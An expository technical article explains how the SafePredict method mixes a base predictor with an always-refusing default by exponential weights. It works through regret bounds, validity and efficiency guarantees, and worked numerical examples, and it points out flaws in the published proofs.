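# Mixing a predictor with a refusing default by exponential weights

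## Predictions, refusals and weighted experts

Most machine-learning models return an answer for every input, even when the answer is probably wrong. A model with a reject option can decline to answer. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues trace research on this idea back to 1970 and see the need for it mainly in decision support, where mistakes can have severe consequences.

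One family of methods decides when to withhold a prediction by keeping two weights, one for a trained model (the base predictor) and one for a default that always refuses. Both weights change with the losses observed so far, and the base predictor's weight is the probability that its next prediction is released. The best-known of these methods, *SafePredict* (Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues, 2017), wraps around any base predictor to keep the error rate of the released predictions at or below a target the user picks. This section starts with the older method underlying it, which handles any number of predictors.

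### What a refusal is

A refusal, or abstention, is a round in which the system issues no prediction. What happens next depends on the application. Kocak and colleagues suggest that in medical diagnosis, a refusal may prompt doctors to collect more information about the patient or send the case to a human expert for closer examination. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes this as a division of labour, in which the classifier takes the easy cases and leaves specialists more time for the difficult ones. Because refusals leave work for someone else, a system that refuses everything is useless even though it makes no errors.

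A system usually decides whether to refuse by looking at the current case. A classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, and the system refuses when the highest probability falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold produces more refusals, and practitioners plot the trade-off between errors and refusals as an error-reject curve. Hendrickx and colleagues describe two possible sources of low confidence, ambiguity (the input fits several labels) and novelty (the input resembles little in the training data). The weighted pair in its basic form uses only the record of past losses, so it responds to how well the base predictor has done recently and not to how ambiguous or novel the current case looks.

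The word "refusal" usually means something else when applied to chatbots. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that OpenAI traditionally trained the models behind ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) separates such safety-based refusals, which respond to harmful requests, from knowledge-based ones, which respond to a lack of the knowledge needed for a reliable answer. Withholding a doubtful prediction is much closer to the knowledge-based kind, since the concern is error rather than harm. But a chatbot's refusal is itself an output of the model, whereas here the base predictor always produces a prediction and a separate rule determines whether anyone gets to use it. A withheld prediction can still be scored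 once the right answer is known.

### Prediction round by round

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, contrasts two ways of using data. In batch learning an algorithm analyses a training set once and then ships the result, which stays fixed from that moment on. In online learning the collection of data, the analysis and the application form a loop. The loop runs in rounds, numbered 1 to T, and with a refusal rule in place each round goes as follows:

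1. A case arrives, such as a scan or an email.
2. The base predictor produces a prediction for it.
3. The refusal rule releases the prediction or withholds it.
4. The true label becomes known.
5. The system records the base predictor's loss, a number between 0 and 1, and updates the weights.

For classification, the loss is normally 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. Dividing errors on another scale by the largest possible error puts them in the same range. Apart from requiring losses between 0 and 1, Kocak and colleagues assume nothing about the cases, the labels or how the base predictor works.

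Step 4 also implicitly assumes full feedback, meaning that the label arrives in every round, including rounds that ended in a refusal. Seldin's standard example is the stock market, where an investor sees tomorrow's price of every stock, bought or not, and can work out how any other portfolio would have done. Medicine is the standard counterexample, because a doctor observes the outcome of the treatment given but not of the alternatives. Models of abstention differ in whether they make this assumption. *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (Neu and Zhivotovskiy, 2020) lets the learner see the true outcome even after abstaining, and contrasts this with earlier work by Cortes and colleagues in which abstaining hides it.

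Which model is realistic depends largely on what happens after a refusal. A radiologist who reads every refused scan supplies the label, but if a bank turns away every refused loan application, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

### Why past accuracy may not carry over

Most error guarantees in machine learning assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each case is drawn from the same fixed population and no draw influences another. Under this assumption, past error rates are good evidence about future ones, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated. For example, if a fixed classifier is tested on 10,000 labelled cases, the probability that its true error rate exceeds its test error rate by two percentage points or more is at most e^(−2 × 10,000 × 0.02²) = e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. This bound comes from Hoeffding's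 inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities.

That number applies only to the population the test set was drawn from. Seldin lists two ways the assumption can fail. If the cases depend on one another, the measured error rate may approach the true one more slowly than the theorem implies, or may never approach it. If new cases come from a different population, the measured rate is still an accurate estimate of the error rate on the old population, but not on the new one, and a larger test set from the old population does not help. Spam filtering is the classic example, because spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter. Sometimes the predictions themselves cause the shift. Past data may predict congestion on a network link quite well, but the forecast becomes wrong once operators reroute traffic because of it.

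Refusal rules have the same problem. Suppose a hospital sets a confidence threshold so that 2 percent of the accepted predictions on last year's scans were wrong. A new scanner can change both the confidence scores and the errors, so the error rate at that threshold may no longer be 2 percent. Kocak and colleagues raise the same problem for conformal prediction, a framework that turns confidence scores into predictions or refusals with a provable bound on the error probability. The bound requires exchangeable data, which in practice means roughly i.i.d. data, but in an online setting errors may come in runs and the data source may drift or even be adversarial.

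The alternative is to drop the assumption and prove a guarantee that holds for every possible sequence of losses. Such a guarantee can be relative, but it cannot ensure any absolute level of accuracy, because some sequence of labels makes every prediction wrong.

### Expert advice and regret

An "expert" here is any source of predictions, such as a person, a neural network or a rule that always gives the same answer. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, a report whose first versions date from 1989, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) considered a learner who has a pool of prediction algorithms and reason to believe that one of them will do well, but doesn't know which. An earlier method, the Halving Algorithm, follows the majority of the pool members that have never erred and discards a member at its first mistake. This works if some member is perfect, but otherwise the algorithm eventually discards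 them all. Littlestone and Warmuth instead keep every member and reduce its weight when it errs. Each member starts with weight 1, and the master algorithm makes the prediction whose supporters have the larger total weight. When the master errs, it multiplies the weight of each member that was wrong by a fixed factor below 1. If the best member of a pool of N makes m mistakes, the master makes at most a constant times (log N + m) mistakes on any sequence.

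Vovk's *Aggregating Strategies* (1990) generalized both this algorithm and Bayes' rule, and its result also holds for any sequence of outcomes. Later authors usually credit the exponential-weights method to both Vovk and the team of Littlestone and Warmuth. The method is also called Hedge, multiplicative weights and randomized weighted majority.

The yardstick in this theory is regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a chosen comparison strategy. Unless someone says otherwise, the comparison is with the single expert that turns out best over all T rounds:

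regret = (learner's total loss) − (smallest total loss of any one expert)

If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss exceeds the best expert's by at most an amount that goes to zero as T grows.

The obvious strategy, following whichever expert has the smallest loss so far, works very well on i.i.d. data but can do badly otherwise, as De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) show in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*. If one expert's losses are ½, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the other's are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, then from the second round on the current leader is always the expert about to lose 1. The strategy therefore loses in nearly every round, while each expert loses in only about half of them, so the regret after T rounds is about T/2.

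Switching leaders more cautiously does not fix this as long as the learner's choice is predictable, because whoever sets the labels can work out the next prediction and make it wrong. The learner can instead draw an expert at random, with probability equal to its weight. Whoever sets the labels may then know the weights but not which expert will be drawn. Littlestone and Warmuth found that a randomized version of their algorithm can bring its expected long-run rate of mistakes arbitrarily close to the best expert's, a factor of two better than their limiting bound for the deterministic version.

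### The exponential-weights update

Let w_i be the current weight of expert i, with all N weights summing to 1, and let ℓ_i be its loss in the round just finished. The new weight is

new w_i = w_i · e^(−η ℓ_i) / (w_1 · e^(−η ℓ_1) + … + w_N · e^(−η ℓ_N))

The learning rate η sets how strongly one round's loss changes the weights. When η is near zero, the weights barely move, and as η grows without limit, the rule approaches follow-the-leader.

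Here is one update with three experts and η = 0.5.

| Expert | Weight before | Loss | Weight × e^(−0.5 × loss) | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.303 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.0 | 0.300 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.164 | 0.21 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.767 | 1.00 |

Expert A was wrong, so its weight drops from a clear lead to a near tie with B's. Expert C also had a loss, but its weight rises slightly because rescaling raises the weight of any expert that did better than the group. The expected loss of the random draw in this round was 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.58.

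### The standard bound

Start with equal weights of 1/N and keep η fixed. Then for every sequence of losses between 0 and 1,

expected total loss ≤ best expert's total loss + log(N)/η + ηT/8

where log is the natural logarithm. The first extra term is the price of not knowing at the outset which expert is best, and it shrinks as η grows. The second is the price of reacting to each round, and it grows with η. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at η = √(8 log(N)/T), and the bound becomes

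expected total loss ≤ best expert's total loss + √(T log(N)/2)

With three experts and 10,000 rounds, the best η is about 0.03 and the extra loss is at most 74, or 0.0074 per round. With 3,000 experts, the extra loss is at most about 200, so the bound grows slowly as experts are added. If the weights start out unequal, log(1/w) replaces log(N) in the bound for an expert with starting weight w, which makes the bound weaker for an expert that starts with a very low weight.

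De Rooij and colleagues split the proof into two parts. Without rescaling, each expert's weight is multiplied by e^(−η × loss) every round. The total weight starts at 1, and after T rounds it is at least the best expert's own weight, which is (1/N) · e^(−η × best expert's total loss). The mix loss for a round is minus the logarithm of the factor by which the total shrinks, divided by η. In the example it is −log(0.767)/0.5, or 0.531. Because the total weight can't fall below the best expert's weight, the mix losses over all rounds add up to at most the best expert's total loss plus log(N)/η.

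The remaining term is the gap between the mix loss and the expected loss of the draw, which are 0.531 and 0.58 in the example. This gap is at most η/8 per round, and so at most ηT/8 over T rounds. Here the gap is 0.049 and the per-round bound is 0.0625. The bound comes from Hoeffding's lemma, which *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) gives in full. The gap depends on how widely the experts' losses spread under the weights. A quantity between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4, and integrating that bound twice gives η²/8. Dividing by η gives η/8. Seldin's textbook uses a cruder inequality to prove a version with ηT/2 in place of ηT/8, so its optimized bound is twice as large.

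This argument assumes nothing about how the losses arise, and it averages only over the learner's own random draw. The bound therefore holds even if the data drift or an adversary chooses them, provided that the losses stay between 0 and 1 and nobody can foresee the draw.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If every loss is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1, any learner's expected loss over T rounds is T/2. The best of N experts will have lost less by chance, and Seldin recounts that the expected gap between the two approaches √(T log(N)/2) when T and N are large.

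The bound limits the learner's loss only relative to that of the best expert, so it doesn't guarantee reliable predictions. If the best of the three experts is wrong in 30 percent of rounds, the learner may be wrong in slightly more than 30 percent. The bound is useful for controlling errors only when the pool contains an expert whose loss is acceptable by construction, such as a default that always refuses and incurs a fixed loss per round.

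## Setting up the mixture and updating it each round

SafePredict uses exponential weights to mix the base predictor with a default that refuses every case. Kocak and colleagues call this default the "dummy" and assign it a loss of ε in every round, where ε is the highest average loss the user will accept on released predictions. The base predictor's weight, w_P, is also the probability that its prediction is released.

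### Origin and publication

An earlier version of the idea, presented in *Reliable Machine Learning with Refusals* (Shasha, December 2016), used a larger pool of experts and did not need exchangeable data. Conjugate prediction, which Kocak, Shasha and Erkip had published earlier that year, builds on conformal prediction and, like it, does need exchangeable data. Shasha started from the "sleeping experts" framework of Freund, Schapire and Singer, in which each expert may either predict or sit out a case. He added a dummy expert with a fixed loss per round to a pool of N such experts, and the system refused a case whenever it drew the dummy. An expert that sat out a round kept its weight.

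SafePredict keeps the dummy but replaces the N experts with one base predictor, which may be an ensemble and answers every time. According to Kocak's doctoral defence slides, *Reliable Online Prediction with Refuse Option*, the paper was submitted to *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in August 2017, the month the preprint came out. The journal version by Kocak and colleagues appeared in February 2021, but its DOI contains the year 2019, so citations may give 2017, 2019 or 2021.

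### Choices before the first round

The user first picks a loss between 0 and 1 and then a target ε in the same units. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, ε = 0.05 means the user accepts one error in every twenty released predictions. The loss can also be graded. Suppose a weather service treats a temperature error of 20 degrees or more as the worst possible and tolerates an average error of 1 degree. The loss is then the error divided by 20, capped at 1, and ε is again 0.05. A clinic might give a missed tumour a loss of 1 and a false alarm a loss of 0.2. Then ε limits the average loss over released predictions, and the share of wrong predictions can be higher than ε.

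The user also sets the learning rate η and a starting value for w_P strictly between 0 and 1. A starting value of 0 or 1 would never change, because the update only multiplies and rescales the weights.

The default's loss of ε each round is used only to update the weights. When Kocak and colleagues calculate the error rate, they attach no loss to a refusal and divide the expected loss on released predictions by the expected number of releases. If the default's loss were 0 in the update, the base predictor could never do better than the default, and w_P could only stay level or fall. With the loss set to ε, w_P rises in every round where the base predictor's loss is below ε and falls in every round where it is above ε.

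This charge differs from the penalty for refusal in older work on the reject option. According to Kocak and colleagues, that work minimizes the probability of error plus κ times the probability of refusal, where κ is how bad a refusal is compared with an error. SafePredict has no such parameter. If a shortage of radiologists makes refusals harder for a hospital to handle, it can adjust the rule only by raising ε and accepting more errors.

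### One round

After a round in which the base predictor's loss was ℓ, the system computes

new w_P = w_P · e^(−ηℓ) / (w_P · e^(−ηℓ) + w_D · e^(−ηε))

where w_D = 1 − w_P is the default's weight. This is the general update with two experts, one of which always has loss ε. The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
choose ε, η and a starting w_P, with 0 < w_P < 1
for each round:
    get the case and the base predictor's prediction
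    draw u at random, uniformly between 0 and 1
    if u < w_P: release the prediction
    otherwise:  refuse
    observe the true label and compute the loss ℓ
    a = w_P · exp(−η·ℓ)
    b = (1 − w_P) · exp(−η·ε)
    w_P = a / (a + b)
```

With full feedback, the last four lines also run after a refusal, so a base predictor that improves while the system is refusing regains weight. The random draw affects what the user receives but not later weights.

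### The odds form

Dividing the base predictor's weight by the default's makes the update much simpler. The default's new weight is w_D · e^(−ηε) over the same denominator as in the formula for w_P. When one new weight is divided by the other, the denominators cancel:

new w_P / new w_D = (w_P / w_D) · e^(η(ε − ℓ))

The ratio w_P/w_D is the odds of release, so odds of 3 mean a release probability of 0.75. Each round multiplies the odds by a factor that depends only on η and the gap between ε and the loss. A loss equal to ε leaves the odds unchanged, which happens in the weather example when a forecast is off by exactly 1 degree. A forecast off by 3 degrees has a loss of 0.15 and multiplies the odds by e^(−0.1η).

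Multiplying these factors over t rounds gives

odds after t rounds = starting odds · e^(η(εt − L))

where L is the base predictor's total loss so far. The exponent compares the loss the target would have allowed over t rounds, εt, with the loss that actually occurred. Kocak and colleagues prove an upper bound on w_P that equals the right-hand side of this formula, and a matching bound on the probability of refusal. Both follow at once from the odds form, because a probability is never larger than the corresponding odds.

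Suppose ε = 0.05, η = 0.5 and the starting weight is 0.5. Over 1,000 rounds, 50 errors would meet the target exactly. If the base predictor has made 50, w_P is back at 0.5. If it has made 40, the odds are e^5, or about 148 to 1, and w_P is 0.993. If it has made 60, w_P is 0.007. So after 1,000 rounds, release is almost certain at a 4 percent error rate, and refusal is almost certain at 6 percent.

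It makes no difference when the errors happened. Forty errors in the first forty rounds followed by 960 correct predictions lead to the same w_P as forty errors spread evenly, so a base predictor that starts badly needs a long time to recover. (A floor under w_P shortens the wait.)

Seldin defines exponential weights using running totals, with each expert's weight proportional to e^(−η × its total loss so far). With equal starting weights and a fixed η, this gives the same weights as the round-by-round update. If η changes, the two differ because the running-total version applies the new η to the entire history, while the round-by-round version applies it only to losses from then on.

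After a long run of good predictions, w_P is so close to 1 that ordinary floating-point arithmetic can't represent the difference accurately. If 1 − w_P rounds to zero, b is zero in the code above, and w_P stays at 1 no matter how many errors follow. Storing the logarithm of the odds instead of w_P avoids this problem. Each update then just adds η(ε − ℓ) to the stored number, and the program calculates w_P from it only when it has to make a draw.

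### A worked trace

This example again uses ε = 0.05 and η = 0.5, with losses of 0 or 1 and w_P starting at 0.5. If the first prediction is wrong, the base predictor's weight becomes 0.5 × e^(−0.5) = 0.303 before rescaling, and the default's becomes 0.5 × e^(−0.025) = 0.488. The new w_P is 0.303/(0.303 + 0.488) = 0.383. The error multiplies the odds w_P/(1 − w_P), which started at 1, by e^(−0.475) = 0.622. Each later correct prediction multiplies them by e^(0.025) = 1.025.

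| Predictions so far | Log odds | Odds | w_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 1 wrong | −0.475 | 0.622 | 0.383 |
| 1 wrong, 1 correct | −0.450 | 0.638 | 0.389 |
| 1 wrong, 5 correct | −0.350 | 0.705 | 0.413 |
| 1 wrong, 10 correct | −0.225 | 0.799 | 0.444 |
| 1 wrong, 19 correct | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

It takes 19 correct predictions to make up for one error, and they return w_P to exactly 0.5. On the log scale an error subtracts η(1 − ε) and a correct prediction adds ηε. The number of correct predictions needed per error is therefore

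η(1 − ε) / (ηε) = (1 − ε)/ε

The number of correct predictions needed to offset one error does not depend on the learning rate η. With η = 2, the same error would have pushed w_P down to 0.13, but 19 correct predictions would still have restored it to 0.5. The ratio of correct predictions to errors depends only on the target ε: it is 4 to 1 for ε = 0.2, 9 to 1 for ε = 0.1 and 99 to 1 for ε = 0.01. Here it is 19 to 1 because one error in 20 predictions matches the target error rate of 5 percent.

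Whatever the starting value of w_P, each error takes 19 correct predictions to undo. Ten errors in a row lower w_P from 0.5 to below 0.01, and returning to 0.5 takes 190 correct predictions. During most of that time the system refuses nearly everything, even though the base predictor is making no errors.

### Why the release is random

A simpler design would release the prediction whenever w_P is at least 0.5 and refuse otherwise. With the numbers from the trace, this fails against an opponent who knows the rule and controls the labels. The opponent makes the first prediction wrong, and w_P falls to 0.383. The system then refuses, and the opponent lets the base predictor be right for 19 rounds. This brings w_P back to 0.5, so the system releases the next prediction, which the opponent makes wrong, and the cycle repeats. After 20,000 rounds, the base predictor has been wrong in 5 percent of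 them, exactly as the target allows, but all 1,000 predictions the system released were wrong.

Suppose SafePredict runs on the same sequence of losses. In each cycle of 20 rounds, the error comes when w_P is 0.5, so the expected number of released errors is 0.5. Over the 19 correct rounds, w_P rises from 0.383 to just under 0.5, which adds about 8.3 expected releases. The error rate is therefore 0.5 out of about 8.8 releases, or 5.7 percent. The opponent can still place errors in rounds where w_P is relatively high, but each error or correct prediction changes w_P by a limited amount, and a smaller η reduces this advantage.

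Any algorithm whose choices are predictable has this weakness, as follow-the-leader does, and *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) attributes the general result to Cover. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that an opponent can write down all the losses in advance, because it can calculate what a deterministic algorithm will choose. The algorithm then loses in all T rounds, while the best of K experts loses in at most T/K.

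Those proofs let the opponent set every expert's loss. Here the opponent controls only the predictor's loss, because the refusing default's loss is always ε. A deterministic rule can therefore stay safe by refusing every case, but any deterministic rule that keeps releasing predictions can end up with an error rate of 100 percent.

Kocak and colleagues let the opponent know all earlier cases, labels, predictions and release probabilities, but not which predictions the system released. *Online Learning* (2019) describes a stronger opponent, usually called "adaptive", who also knows the results of past draws but not the current one. An "oblivious" opponent has to fix the whole sequence in advance. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that with exponential weights, regret grows more slowly than T against both. In SafePredict, past draws don't affect w_P,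 and because draws are independent, they give no hint about the next one. The current draw must stay secret, however. If a spammer can reproduce the filter's random numbers, the filter is as vulnerable as the threshold rule.

Choosing at random has a drawback even when there is no opponent, because patients with identical scans may be treated differently. When w_P is 0.5, one patient may get an automatic reading while another, within the same hour, is referred to a radiologist. Such differences become rare as w_P approaches 0 or 1.

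### Only past losses count

Kocak and colleagues' general framework lets a refusal rule use the current case and the base predictor's answer to it. SafePredict uses neither, so it is as likely to release the predictor's answer for a blurred scan as for a clear one.

If the base predictor's error rate is constant, released predictions are on average as error-prone as withheld ones, so refusing doesn't filter out errors. Suppose the base predictor is wrong with probability p in every round, independently of earlier rounds. A prediction is released with probability w_P, and it is both released and wrong with probability w_P · p. Dividing the second by the first gives p, the probability that a released prediction is wrong. The same calculation with w_D gives p for withheld predictions.

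Simulations by Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues in *Supplementary Material* support this. They generated 50,000 random losses at a constant error rate, set ε to 5 percent and the starting weight to 0.5, and let the algorithm adjust its own learning rate. The results below are for the algorithm without a floor under w_P.

| Base predictor's error rate | Expected share released | Error rate on released predictions |
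|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 98.5% | 2.5% |
| 4.5% | 59.2% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 8.2% |
| 25% | under 0.1% | 24.6% |

In the second row, the system withheld about 20,000 predictions and the error rate didn't improve. The 8.2 percent in the third row is based on only about 350 expected releases, so chance could easily explain why it is lower than 10 percent.

The odds form explains why the share released varies so much. With a constant error rate p, the log odds change by η(ε − p) per round on average. At η = 0.5 and p = 2.5 percent, w_P climbs from 0.5 to 0.95 in about 240 rounds. At p = 4.5 percent, the average gain per round is only a fifth as large, so the same climb takes about 1,200 rounds. (The simulations took longer because the algorithm lowered its learning rate as it went.) If p stays above the target ε, the log odds drift downward and the system ends up refusing almost everything,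 without making the base predictor any more accurate.

The method lowers the error rate when the base predictor has good and bad periods. In another simulation by Kocak and colleagues, the base predictor's error rate switched between 2.5 and 25 percent over six stretches of equal length. Its overall error rate was close to 14 percent, compared with 4.7 percent for the released predictions. The improvement came entirely from the timing of the releases. The released error rate was still higher than the 2.5 percent of the good stretches, because w_P falls only after a bad stretch has produced some errors. The method released only 15.5 percent of predictions, while an oracle that knew the true error rate at every moment released 50 percent.

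Hard cases scattered among easy ones get no protection. Suppose 97 percent of a hospital's scans are routine and the base predictor is wrong on 1 percent of them, while the other 3 percent show a rare condition and the predictor is wrong on 30 percent of them. The overall error rate is about 1.9 percent, below a target of 5 percent, so w_P approaches 1 and the mixture issues predictions for nearly all the rare scans, with a 30 percent error rate. If the hospital can recognize the rare scans beforehand, it can run a separate mixture for them with its own weights, though each mixture then learns from fewer cases. Otherwise it needs a filter based on the scan itself, such as a confidence threshold.

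## What the error guarantee says and where it stops

SafePredict's guarantee limits the error rate introduced earlier, which is the expected total loss on released predictions divided by the expected number of releases. This rate equals L*/T*, where L* is the sum of w_P times the base predictor's loss over all rounds, and T* is the sum of w_P over all rounds.

### Validity and efficiency

Kocak and colleagues call a refusal rule valid if it meets either of two conditions as the stream gets longer:

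- T* grows without limit and lim sup L*/T* ≤ ε, or
- T* never exceeds some fixed number.

The "lim sup" means that the error rate may sometimes exceed ε, but only by amounts that shrink to zero. The 2017 preprint by Kocak and colleagues gave only the lim sup condition, which has no clear meaning when T* stops growing. The later version fixes this by counting a rule as valid if it eventually stops predicting.

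Efficiency is T*/T, the expected share of rounds in which the system releases a prediction. A rule is efficient if the share of refusals goes to zero, and it has the finite refusal property if the expected number of refusals stays below a fixed number however long the stream runs.

Validity holds for any base predictor, but efficiency requires an assumption about it, because nobody can safely release a bad predictor's output. Kocak and colleagues prove the finite refusal property for a base predictor whose long-run error rate is strictly below ε. The odds of refusal then shrink by a roughly constant factor per round, so the refusal probabilities have a finite sum, like a geometric series. With ε = 0.05, η = 0.5, a starting weight of 0.5 and evenly spread errors at a rate of 2.5 percent, the total is about 56 refusals, even if the stream never ends.

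The number of refusals is guaranteed to be finite only if the base predictor's error rate is strictly below the target. The paper's abstract extends the guarantee to any error rate that does not exceed the target, but a predictor that hits the target exactly can be refused forever. If it is wrong in every twentieth round, w_P keeps cycling between 0.38 and 0.5, and the system refuses more than half of all cases.

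The theorem's condition on the learning rate is also too loose. It requires only that ηT grow without limit, which η = 1/√T satisfies. In the example with a 2.5 percent error rate, this choice gives about 6,200 refusals in 50,000 rounds and 62,000 in 5 million. The share of refusals still goes to zero, so the rule is efficient, but the number of refusals keeps growing. A fixed η avoids this problem but creates one for validity, as the bound below shows.

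### Why the standard regret bound is too weak

The standard bound for exponential weights holds for a comparison with any expert in the pool, including the default. The default's total loss is εT, and the mixture's expected total loss is L* plus ε for every expected refusal. Writing w_D,1 for the default's starting weight, the bound becomes

L* + ε(T − T*) ≤ εT + log(1/w_D,1)/η + ηT/8

The charges for refusals cancel when ε(T − T*) moves to the right-hand side. Choosing the best η and dividing by T* then gives

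L*/T* ≤ ε + √(T log(1/w_D,1)/2) / T*

The bound is loose when the system releases few predictions, because the square root grows with the total number of rounds, including those in which the system almost certainly refuses, while the denominator counts only releases. With T = 50,000 and a starting weight of 0.5, the square root is about 132, so for T* = 200 the bound allows an excess error rate of 132/200, or about 0.66. For a target of 5 percent, it guarantees only that the error rate is below 71 percent.

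A longer stream doesn't necessarily help either. If T* grows more slowly than √T, the excess this bound allows never goes to zero, so the bound can't establish validity. A T* of a few hundred is realistic for a poor predictor. In the simulations described earlier, a base predictor with a constant 10 percent error rate had about 350 expected releases in 50,000 rounds.

### The refined bound, step by step

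Kocak and colleagues replace T under the square root with V*, the variance of the number of releases. V* is the sum of w_P · w_D over all rounds, so a round adds almost nothing to it when release or refusal is nearly certain. Their proof uses the mix loss, as the proof of the standard bound does, and each step is short because there are only two experts.

**Define the mix loss.** In a round where the base predictor's loss is ℓ, the mix loss m is the number that satisfies

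e^(−ηm) = w_P · e^(−ηℓ) + w_D · e^(−ηε)

The right-hand side is the denominator of the weight update.

**Follow the default's weight.** The update multiplies w_D by e^(−ηε) and divides it by e^(−ηm), so

new w_D = w_D · e^(η(m − ε))

After T rounds the default's weight is w_D,1 · e^(η(M − εT)), where M is the total of the mix losses. A weight can't exceed 1. Taking logarithms therefore gives

M ≤ εT + log(1/w_D,1)/η

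**Return to the expected loss.** The mixture's expected loss in a round is w_P · ℓ + w_D · ε. It is never smaller than the mix loss, and de Rooij and colleagues call the difference the mixability gap. Adding the gaps to M gives the mixture's expected total loss, L* + ε(T − T*). The charges for refusals cancel as before, leaving

L* ≤ εT* + log(1/w_D,1)/η + (sum of the gaps)

**Bound each gap by a variance.** The standard proof allows η/8 for every gap. Kocak and colleagues instead use the inequality

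gap ≤ η × (variance of the loss under the current weights)

The loss is ℓ with probability w_P and ε with probability w_D, so its variance is w_P · w_D · (ℓ − ε)². If ε is below ½, as the theorem assumes, ℓ and ε differ by at most 1 − ε. Each gap is then at most η(1 − ε)² · w_P · w_D, and the gaps add up to at most η(1 − ε)²V*. (One line of the published proof divides by (1 − ε)² where it should multiply, but the theorem has the correct form.)

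**Divide by T\*.** The result is

L*/T* − ε ≤ [log(1/w_D,1)/η + (1 − ε)²ηV*] / T*

For a given V*, the right-hand side is smallest at η = √(log(1/w_D,1)/V*)/(1 − ε), where it equals

2(1 − ε) · √(log(1/w_D,1) · V*) / T*

V* can't exceed T*, because w_P · w_D is never larger than w_P. With T* = 200, ε = 0.05 and a starting weight of 0.5, the excess is therefore at most 1.9 × √(0.693 × 200)/200, or about 0.11, whatever the length of the stream. The table compares the two bounds for T = 50,000, using the largest possible V* for each T*.

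| Expected releases (T*) | Excess allowed by the standard bound | Excess allowed by the refined bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.6 (no information) | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 | 0.066 | 0.035 |
| 20,000 | 0.0066 | 0.0087 |

The last row shows that the refined bound isn't always the smaller of the two. When w_P stays at intermediate values for most of the stream, V* is a large fraction of T, and the standard bound is smaller because it has a better constant.

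Validity follows from the refined bound because √V*/T* is at most 1/√T*, which goes to zero as releases accumulate. This requires η to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√V*. Nobody knows V* in advance, so a practical version has to adjust η during the run.

A fixed η does not guarantee validity. Against the alternating opponent described earlier, with η = 0.5 and a target of 5 percent, the released error rate stays at 5.7 percent even as T* grows without limit.

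The same example shows how loose the bound can be. In each cycle of 20 rounds, the expected released errors exceed the target by about 0.06, but the variance term in the bound allows an excess of 2.2. Most of this slack comes from replacing (ℓ − ε)² with (1 − ε)². At ε = 0.05, a correct prediction has a squared difference of 0.0025, but the bound uses 0.9025. Keeping the actual squared differences would reduce the variance term to about 0.12.

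### Which learning rates the proof covers

Kocak and colleagues state the theorem for any η above zero. That is too broad, because the inequality between the gap and the variance fails when η is large. They cite a lemma by de Rooij and colleagues for it, but the lemma has a different factor. In the preprint version by de Rooij and colleagues, for losses between 0 and 1, it is

gap ≤ ((e^η − η − 1)/η) × variance

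For small η the factor is close to η/2, so the simpler inequality holds easily. But the factor exceeds η once e^η is larger than 1 + η + η², which happens at η ≈ 1.79.

The published version of the lemma by de Rooij and colleagues depends on how much the experts' losses differ in a given round. If they differ by at most s, the simpler inequality follows whenever sη is below about 1.79. In SafePredict, s is at most 1 − ε, so the proof works for η up to 1.79/(1 − ε), or about 1.89 when ε = 0.05. A better analysis could not raise this threshold, because the inequality fails above it. An error when w_P is close enough to 1 then always produces a gap larger than η times the variance.

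The theorem can fail along with the inequality. Suppose the stream has only one round, with w_P = 0.999, η = 10 and ε = 0.05, and the prediction is wrong. Then L* and T* are both 0.999, and the error rate is 1. The bound is

0.05 + [log(1000)/10 + 0.95² × 10 × 0.999 × 0.001] / 0.999 ≈ 0.75

The form with the best η gives an even worse result here, about 0.21, because V* is tiny and the formula for the best η returns a value near 88, far outside the range the proof covers.

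Going past the threshold doesn't always break the bound. With ε = 0.05, one-round counterexamples begin only at η ≈ 4.1. A version that holds for every η follows from the lemma as de Rooij and colleagues state it. With x = η(1 − ε), it replaces (1 − ε)²ηV* with

(1 − ε) · ((e^x − x − 1)/x) · V*

In the one-round example this gives a bound of about 2.1, which is true but useless.

The error has little effect on ordinary use. With a starting weight of 0.5, the first round alone adds 0.25 to V*, which keeps the best η within the permitted range. A system that starts with w_P close to 1 needs an explicit cap on η. At small learning rates, the original lemma improves the result, because using a factor near η/2 lowers the excess from 0.11 to about 0.08 in the example with 200 expected releases.

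### One run can differ from the average

L*/T* is a ratio of two expected counts, so it isn't the error rate a user sees in a particular run. Suppose there is a single round, w_P = 0.1, and the prediction will be wrong. The expected numbers of released errors and releases are both 0.1, so L*/T* is 1. But in nine runs out of ten, the system releases nothing and makes no error.

Other work measures the error rate differently. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) deals with sets of possible labels, where an error means the true label lies outside the set. Its false coverage rate is the share of errors among selected cases, averaged over runs, with a run counted as zero if it has no selected cases. In the one-round example, that average would be 0.1. A guarantee for one measure doesn't necessarily hold for the other.

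If the losses don't depend on earlier draws, the draws are independent, and the realised excess (the loss on released predictions minus ε times the number of releases) has a standard deviation of at most (1 − ε)√V*. With 200 expected releases and ε = 0.05, this is at most about 13 errors, while the bound on the expected excess is about 22 errors. Bad luck in the draws can therefore add several percentage points to the error rate, even if the expected rate is on target.

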